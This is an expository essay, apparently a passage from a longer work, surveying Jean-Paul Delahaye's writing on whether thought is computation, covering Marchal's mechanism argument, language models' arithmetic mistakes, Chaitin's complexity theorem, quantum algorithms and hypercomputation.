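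Hardcastle objects in a 1993 reply, *Conscious Computations*, that the same reasoning would rule out multiplication programs. Suppose a multiplying machine made of water tanks happens to receive only problems in which one number is zero. It always gives the answer zero, and most of its equipment stays idle. Without that equipment it would not be running a multiplication program, but nobody concludes that such programs are impossible. Hardcastle distinguishes a particular calculation, which depends only on what is happening now, from running a program, which also depends on what would happen with other inputs. She likens a momentary experience to the particular calculation.

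Hardcastle has to accept two hard-to-accept conclusions. One is that Olympia's bare arm has the toothache, and the other is that leaves blowing about in her garden would briefly have an experience if they fell into the pattern of her brain. In effect she gives up claim 2. The philosopher Eric Barnes gives an answer that is easier to accept in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), where he argues that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Olympia's arm moves along regardless of the water, so Olympia was never running the program, and the three claims don't conflict. This saves the computational theory, but it makes computation depend on the causes at work, which is close to Maudlin's conclusion.

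### Physics without looking

The third premise, arithmetical realism, holds that numbers exist, and that statements about them are true or false, whether or not anyone thinks about them or any universe contains them. Programs can be coded as numbers, so they exist in the same way, and the program for calculating primes existed before anybody wrote it. If I am a program, and a program needs no matter, then I don't need any either.

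Matter then needs an explanation, which Marchal illustrates with the example of dropping a pen. Your state just before you let go occurs infinitely often among the dovetailer's computations, with many different continuations, and like the traveller to the Moon and Mars, you can't tell which one you will experience. Your expectations should depend on how common each kind of continuation is. The law that pens fall would then be a statistic about computations, and one could in principle derive it without observation. This is why Marchal thinks physics must follow from the theory of computation.

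He thinks it follows without Olympia if the physical universe is big enough and lasts long enough to run a dovetailer. He uses Olympia to answer those who object that the universe is too small. Standish adds that if quantum mechanics describes many parallel worlds, the unexpected inputs occur in some of them, so Olympia's jammed machinery is not idle. But in that case every possible human experience occurs somewhere, so the dovetailer argument applies anyway.

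Probability is a serious difficulty for Marchal's theory. The theory needs probabilities over infinitely many copies, and Delahaye's hourly copying machine has already shown that these can't all be equally likely. Standish proposes giving shorter programs more weight, halving it for each additional binary digit. That makes the sums finite, but the theory must still predict a world like ours. In some programs, you let go of the pen and it turns into a pigeon, and the theory is wrong unless such programs are extremely rare.

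Delahaye welcomes the fact that experience could count for or against the theory, though he says he wouldn't dare speak of proof. The only result he can report concerns provability logic, which grew out of Gödel's theorems and describes what a consistent machine can prove about itself. Marchal developed a version that resembles the logic Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann had proposed for quantum measurements. Delahaye thinks it is too early to tell whether the resemblance is more than a coincidence. It does not provide a law of motion or a number that a physicist could measure.

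According to his final diagram, anyone who finds the conclusion incredible must give up at least one of the three premises. He says that many people give up mechanism, but that perhaps arithmetical realism is the one to drop. This is a little surprising, because earlier in the column he calls realism about numbers and programs hard to reject. Intuitionists, who regard mathematical objects as constructions of the mind, do reject it.

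A sceptic may not need to go that far. Realism guarantees that the statement "this program is in that state after a thousand steps" is true even if nobody runs the program, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody feels anything. To get from such truths to experience, Marchal needs to show that experience never depends on matter, and Olympia shows at most that it doesn't depend only on matter in motion. It might also depend on a machine's idle parts, which are still matter. Maudlin considers this possibility but finds it inexplicable that an untouched piece of metal should make such a difference. A materialist may still find that easier to accept than a universe without matter. Marchal accepts that convinced materialists can treat his result as a reason to reject mechanism.

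### Judging machines by what they do

Nobody can yet perform Monsieur Martin's operation. Delahaye suggested a more practical test in December 1999, when he remarked that artificial intelligence would have to prove itself by its achievements. His example in Pour la Science was a program that beat people by exploiting their inability to imitate chance.

Such a program can be very simple. The player repeatedly chooses heads or tails, and the program tries to guess each choice in advance. People who want to appear random switch too often and avoid long runs. The program counts what the player has done after each recent sequence, such as two heads in a row, and bets on the same thing happening again. It would guess a tossed coin correctly half the time, but it does better against a person because it keeps accurate counts and the person doesn't.

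Delahaye returned to the question in *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage* (2024), when chatbots had become popular. He explained that a large language model is a function that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The cat is playing with a", it might give "ball" 50%, "mouse" 33% and "rocket" 0.2%. He was impressed by the stories and explanations that chatbots produced this way, but not by their logic. One answer said that 3 to the power of 10 is even, just after the chatbot had stated that a product of odd numbers is odd. Another answer gave 101 as the only prime multiple of 3 between 100 and 200. Nobody understood in detail how the models reached their answers, and he called them black boxes.

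In the same column, he describes waking one morning, still half in a dream, and wondering how his brain could invent stories so far beyond his waking imagination. He asks whether we too have a probabilistic function that produces a dream from one second to the next, as a language model produces words. This question is as close as he comes in the column to suggesting that human thought works like a program.

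By September 2025, Delahaye was reporting that people could no longer tell a language model from a human in written conversations lasting a few minutes, and that machines had therefore passed the Turing test. In *IA connexionniste et IA symbolique* (Delahaye, 2025), he draws no conclusion about minds from this and turns to arithmetic. He had asked ChatGPT for 1,234 × 567, which is 699,678. It answered 700,578 and, when he objected, 700,878. He explains that a language model predicts likely digits and doesn't normally carry out the steps of a multiplication.

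The obvious remedy is to let the model use a calculator, as some chatbots already did. Delahaye saw this as part of an old debate over neural AI, which learns from examples, and symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules. Symbolic programs are easier to understand, more reliable and much cheaper to run, but neural ones had overtaken them at translation and the game of Go. He reported growing support for combining the two, and compared the combination to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. He was unsure whether this would be really useful in mathematical research, and thought generative AI was still far from replacing proof assistants, the programs that check proofs line by line.

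He acknowledged that generative AI had already helped to prove some interesting theorems. One system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, had shown how well the two approaches can work together. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A neural network proposed the steps of each proof, and the proof assistant Lean checked them. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

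Other tasks went less well. Delahaye's 2025 column includes a picture that Dall-E, an image generator, made when asked for a woman looking at herself in a mirror. The picture is attractive, but the reflection is wrong. Delahaye wrote that nobody knew how to correct such a mistake directly, and that one could only show the system thousands of correct reflections and hope that it improved.

These results show what machines can do. AlphaProof's solutions, for example, refute the claim that no machine could solve an Olympiad problem. The results are much weaker evidence about what we are, because two systems can get the same answer in quite different ways, as a pocket calculator and a child with a pencil do. Delahaye's guessing program even won because it did not work like its opponent. Machines' failures are no better evidence that thought isn't a computation. If an image generator gets a reflection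 wrong, it doesn't follow that a painter who gets it right is doing something no program could do.

Evidence about human thought has to come from studying human beings. In 2024 Delahaye mentioned research that compared signals in an AI system with electrical signals from the human brain and suggested that the two learn language by similar processes. If such findings held up, they would support the idea that part of our thinking is computation, but they would not settle whether Monsieur Martin woke up.

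## What can no computer do, and would a quantum computer change that?

If thought is a computation, then we can't do anything that no computer can do. Pégny's philosophy thesis, *Sur les limites empiriques du calcul* (2013), distinguishes two limits. No program can solve certain problems, such as the halting problem, however long it runs. A program could solve other problems in principle, but not in any time we could wait for.

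The physicist Serge Haroche explained the second limit in a February 2002 lecture. In the Collège de France's *Les algorithmes quantiques*, a problem with n binary digits counts as easy if the time to solve it grows like a fixed power of n, and as hard if it grows exponentially. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. One that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for 40 trillion years on a machine doing a billion steps a second.

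### Hercules and the hydra

The hydra in Delahaye's November 1999 column in *Pour la Science* is a tree whose necks branch upwards from the body and end in heads. Hercules cuts off one head at a time, together with the last segment of its neck. If that segment grew directly from the body, nothing grows back. Otherwise the hydra grows copies of the segment just below the cut, with everything still attached to it, one for each cut Hercules has made so far.

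Hercules faces a hydra with a single neck that forks into two heads. His first cut leaves a neck with one head, and one copy grows beside it. His second cut removes one of these heads. This leaves a stump, which counts as a head, and two copies of it grow. The third cut does the same to the other neck, and three copies grow. Seven heads now sit directly on the body, so Hercules needs seven more cuts, ten in all. If the neck had forked into three heads, and he always attacked the neck with the most heads, he would need 66 cuts.

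Hercules always wins, whichever heads he chooses. Each cut may replace one part of the tree with many, but the new parts are simpler, and this can't continue for ever. Mathematicians prove this by labelling each hydra with a transfinite ordinal and showing that every cut lowers the label, since a descending sequence of ordinals always ends. Set theory can prove that Hercules beats every hydra, but Peano's axioms for arithmetic cannot.

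A computer can play the battle to the end, given a particular hydra, a rule for choosing heads and enough time. Only the general statement that the battle ends for every hydra cannot be proved from Peano's axioms, and a stronger system proves it.

### A ceiling on provable complexity

Delahaye's own research field has a limit that applies to every formal system. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence s of 0s and 1s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints s and stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences of that length. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

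No program can calculate K(s) for every s. Running all the shorter programs to see which of them print s won't always work, because some never stop and no algorithm can identify all of those.

Formal systems face a similar obstacle. Delahaye's December 1999 column in *Pour la Science* reports a theorem of Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, that a formal system can establish the exact complexity of only finitely many sequences. He doesn't give the proof, but it is short. Take any effective, consistent system with enough arithmetic, and write a program that does the following:

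1. Go through all the system's proofs, shortest first.
2. Stop at the first proof of a statement of the form "K(s) is greater than 2,000".
3. Print the sequence s in that statement.

Suppose this program takes 1,000 binary digits, plus 11 for the number 2,000. If the system proves that some sequence has a complexity greater than 2,000, the program will find the first such proof and print the sequence. A program of only 1,011 digits will then have printed a sequence that supposedly needs more than 2,000, so the system has proved something false. A consistent system can't do this, because it could also prove the opposite by checking the short program's run step by step. The system therefore contains no such proof, and the program searches forever.

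Doubling the number 2,000 adds only one digit to the program, so the argument works for every larger number. Each system has a complexity limit that it can't prove any particular sequence exceeds. Only finitely many sequences fall below this limit, because only finitely many programs are that short.

Mathematicians can formalise almost everything they do in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Drawing on Chaitin's work, Delahaye estimates that this theory can never prove that a particular sequence has a complexity above 100,000. A new axiom can raise this limit but not remove it. The theory does prove that infinitely many sequences exceed the limit, and anyone who tosses a coin 200,000 times will almost certainly produce one, but the theory can't prove that the sequence they produced is that complex.

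Chaitin also had an equation printed that has 12,000 variables and a parameter n. For each value of n, the equation has either finitely or infinitely many whole-number solutions. Any given formal system can determine which is true for only finitely many values of n.

### Do mathematicians need to care?

Most don't. Delahaye quotes the mathematician Jean Dieudonné, who wrote that 95 per cent of his colleagues couldn't care less what logicians and philosophers get up to. The December column describes a long quarrel. Mathematicians pointed out that nobody had written out a Gödel sentence for set theory in full, and that no mathematician could make sense of one. Logicians responded with undecidable statements about tilings, algebra and games. In one type of game, player A chooses a positive whole number a₁, player B chooses b₁, and they go on alternating up to b₃. B wins if the numbers satisfy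 a fixed equation, such as:

7(b₁ + a₂) + 3 + a₁ + a₃ = (b₂ + 2)(b₃ + 2) + a₁ + a₃

Here A can always win by choosing a₂ so that 7(b₁ + a₂) + 3 is prime, which is possible because infinitely many primes have the form 7n + 3. Once a₁ and a₃ cancel, B would have to write that prime as a product of two numbers greater than 1. But no general method can analyse every game of this type. For each formal system, there is a game B can win in which the system can't establish B's correct reply to some opening move.

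Mathematicians objected that such examples were the statements of Gödel and Turing in disguise, and that no specialist would have looked at these equations otherwise. The hydra contains no disguised logic, but logicians had invented it to serve as an example, and set theory settles it. By 1999 logicians had still not found an undecidable statement that number theorists already cared about. Fermat's last theorem was a candidate, because Andrew Wiles's proof of 1994 uses set theory and nobody knew whether Peano's axioms were enough to prove it. The philosopher Daniel Isaacson maintained that they are enough to prove every purely arithmetical truth. Patrick Cegielski and Olivier Sudac gave this view some support by proving, within Peano arithmetic, theorems about prime numbers that had first been proved with stronger methods.

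Delahaye wonders whether mathematicians have sound instincts. Solomon Feferman and Stephen Simpson had developed systems that contain the mathematics physicists need but leave the same arithmetical statements undecidable as Peano's axioms do. He suggests that these systems may be the true mathematics and that the extra power of set theory may be a convenient illusion. That might explain why undecidable statements so rarely cause trouble in practice, but they would still be common. Chaitin's theorem implies that almost every sufficiently long sequence has an undecidable statement about its complexity, though people seldom have a reason to ask how complex a particular sequence is.

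### Qubits compute nothing new

Delahaye's 1995 book *Logique, informatique et paradoxes* covers quantum cryptography, which uses quantum states to protect messages. No known column of his from before 2002 is about quantum computers, so his opinion of them when he wrote *L'intelligence et le calcul* is unknown.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, which may be an atom or a tiny electrical circuit, can be in a superposition of both. Its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. The probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel.

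Suppose an operation turns 0 into an equal mixture of 0 and 1, and turns 1 into the same mixture but with a minus sign on the 1. If we apply it once to a 0 and measure, the result is as random as a coin toss. If we apply it twice before measuring, the result is always 0. The two routes to a 1 have amplitudes of ½ and −½, which cancel, while the two routes to a 0 reinforce each other. This effect is called interference. Coins don't show it, since a second toss is as unpredictable as the first.

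Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, one for each string of ten bits, and each additional qubit doubles the number. A single operation can change all the amplitudes, but a measurement yields only one string. Trying every possible answer at once therefore doesn't help unless the algorithm also makes the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel.

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, described a universal quantum computer meant to perfectly simulate any finite physical system. But as *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* points out, his machine computes no function that an ordinary Turing machine can't. *Quantum Computation*, a survey of the field, explains that an ordinary machine can simulate a quantum computer by calculating all the amplitudes, writing them down and updating the list after each operation. This works as long as the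 quantum computer's settings are computable numbers. A quantum computer therefore can't solve the halting problem, because an ordinary computer could then solve it by simulating the quantum one, and we know that it can't.

Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one is extremely slow. For 300 qubits, the list of amplitudes would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani showed that an ordinary machine can run the simulation with far less memory than the full list would need, but their method still takes exponential time.

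### What a quantum computer does faster

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers. To illustrate the idea with 15, we divide each power of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again. The pattern has length four, so we halve that and compute 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. Some starting numbers don't work, in which case we try another.

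For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern may be far too long to list. A quantum computer puts a vast range of powers into superposition and uses interference so that measurement reveals the pattern's length, leaving only ordinary arithmetic to do. This method is exponentially faster than the known classical ones, but Di Molfetta (2021), in *Les ordinateurs quantiques*, notes that no one has yet rigorously proved that quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that ordinary ones can't.

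Lov Grover's search algorithm has a smaller advantage, but it applies more widely. Suppose we want to find one item in an unsorted list of a million, and we can only check items by querying the list. An ordinary computer may need up to a million queries. Grover's algorithm starts with an amplitude of 1/1,000 for every item. Each round uses one query to reverse the sign of the right item's amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. The right item's amplitude grows by about 2/1,000 in each of the early rounds, and more slowly as it approaches 1. After about 785 rounds, or π/4 times the square root of a million, a measurement almost certainly finds the item. Further rounds reduce the chance of success, which is close to zero again after about 1,570 rounds.

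*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* proves that when a search has no structure to exploit, a quantum algorithm needs at least roughly the square root of the number of possibilities in queries. Finding a random key of 100 binary digits would still take a quantum computer about 2⁵⁰ queries, roughly a million billion.

Shor's algorithm does so much better because it exploits a repeating pattern. A theorem that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in the late 2000s shows that, for yes-or-no questions, an exponential saving in queries requires some rare pattern in the input. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the start-up PSI, announced the proof in November. PSI's research system found it on the third day of a run with an unreleased Anthropic model, and the proof assistant Lean verified it.

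If a quantum computer answers yes or no after T queries to a long string of bits, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. By the theorem, unless this polynomial hardly varies, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, however long the string. An ordinary computer can read that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, find an influential bit in what remains, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer. For all but a small fraction of strings, the number of bits it must read grows only like a fixed power of T.

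Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, corrects people who thought this result was the end of quantum computing. The result doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose inputs have the necessary pattern, or simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally don't work by querying an unknown string. It also doesn't cover search problems, for which Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum advantage on random inputs in 2022.

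NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling puzzles, have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that these problems still appear to be hard for quantum computers after decades of effort.

### From seven qubits to a hundred

Quantum computers were tiny when Delahaye's book came out. In December 2001, a team from IBM and Stanford University reported factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm, using seven qubits that were the nuclei of atoms in a specially made molecule.

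Qubits lose their superposition at the slightest disturbance, and in 1996 Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called a large quantum computer "the experimenter's nightmare". La Recherche's *Comment calculer «quantique»* (2006) reported real progress but no prospect of complex calculations soon. In 2019 Google's 53-qubit Sycamore processor took about 200 seconds to perform a task that would then have taken the best supercomputers far longer. The task, sampling the output of random circuits, was a demonstration rather than a useful calculation, and researchers later found much faster ways to do it on classical computers.

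Useful quantum computers will need error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable qubit over many unreliable physical ones. In 2021 Di Molfetta wrote that this would take thousands of physical qubits and was at least ten years away. In December 2024 Google reported that using more physical qubits for each reliable one reduced the error rate on its 105-qubit Willow chip, an important step. In 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common size in encryption, would take nearly a million physical qubits and less than a week. As of 2026, quantum computers still can't factor such numbers.

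### Why Penrose needs new physics

Penrose's argument from Gödel is meant to show that mathematicians do something no Turing machine can do. Even a perfect quantum computer could not do such a thing. If the brain were a quantum computer, a Turing machine could simulate it, however slowly. The randomness of quantum measurements doesn't help either, since tossing coins doesn't let a machine compute any additional functions.

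Penrose therefore proposes a change to quantum theory. In the standard account, a superposition evolves smoothly until someone measures it, and then it collapses at random to one result. Penrose thinks that collapse is a physical process that needs no observer. An object in a superposition of two places would bend space-time in two different ways, and he suggests that gravity makes such a state unstable, so that the greater the mass, the sooner it collapses. The outcome would depend on a law that no algorithm can reproduce. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

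Most critics object that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum superpositions to last. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would last about a ten-trillionth of a second at most, while nerve cells need around a thousandth of a second or more to do anything. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in their theory. They calculated that theirs could last up to a ten-thousandth of a second, or longer if the surrounding gel shielded the microtubules.

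If they were right, this would remove one obstacle, but a Turing machine can still simulate long-lived superpositions. Penrose also needs the non-computable law, and no experiment has shown any sign of it. His main reason for expecting such a law is the argument from Gödel, so he can't use the physics to support that argument.

### Infinite calculations

Other people have looked for hypercomputation in known physics. Delahaye introduces the subject in August 2024 with an old paradox. Between eleven o'clock and noon, someone alternately puts ten marbles into an urn and takes one out, halving the wait each time. The number of marbles in the urn grows without limit. But if the marbles are numbered and the person always takes out the lowest number, every marble leaves before noon and the urn ends up empty. Mathematicians accept this result because the count at noon need not be the limit of the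 earlier counts, but physicists reject the story because the hand would eventually have to move faster than light.

A computer that sped up in this way could solve the halting problem. It would run a program for infinitely many steps before noon, and anyone could then see whether the program had stopped. Turing's model excludes this because his machines need infinite time to take infinitely many steps.

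General relativity seems to offer a way round this limit, because time passes differently for different observers. In the scheme Delahaye describes, one computer stays outside a rotating black hole and runs programs for ever, sending a signal whenever one stops. A second computer falls in. According to the equations for an ideal rotating black hole (a Kerr black hole), it can receive every signal the first one ever sends, in a finite time by its own clock, before it reaches an inner horizon. If it has received no signal about a program by then, the program never stops.

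Loïc Villain, a black-hole specialist at the University of Tours, told Delahaye that these equations describe a hole that has always existed and never changes. A single crumb falling in would transform the interior, because the hole amplifies incoming energy exponentially. The accumulated signals would very probably destroy the receiving computer, which couldn't send its results out of the hole anyway. Delahaye concludes that the scheme has no physical credibility today. He reports, however, that the philosopher John Manchak thinks the wider question of whether relativity permits such calculations is still open.

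Tien Kieu devised a quantum procedure intended to determine whether any given equation has whole-number solutions, which no Turing machine can do in general. Pégny discusses doubts about whether it gives correct answers and whether anyone could carry it out.

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann proved in the 1990s that neural networks could compute more than Turing machines if their settings were arbitrary real numbers, with infinitely many digits. Delahaye accepts the mathematics but explains why it is no use in practice. Once all programs are numbered, there is a number α whose nth binary digit is 0 if program n stops and 1 if it doesn't. A network with α as one of its settings could solve the halting problem by reading off the digits, but someone would first have to solve the halting problem to set the network to α. When Siegelmann limits the settings to fractions or to a fixed number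 of digits, her networks can do no more than a Turing machine. *Hypercomputation* (2012) reports the logician Robert Solovay's point that Deutsch's quantum computer could also compute the uncomputable if one of its settings had the answers hidden in it.
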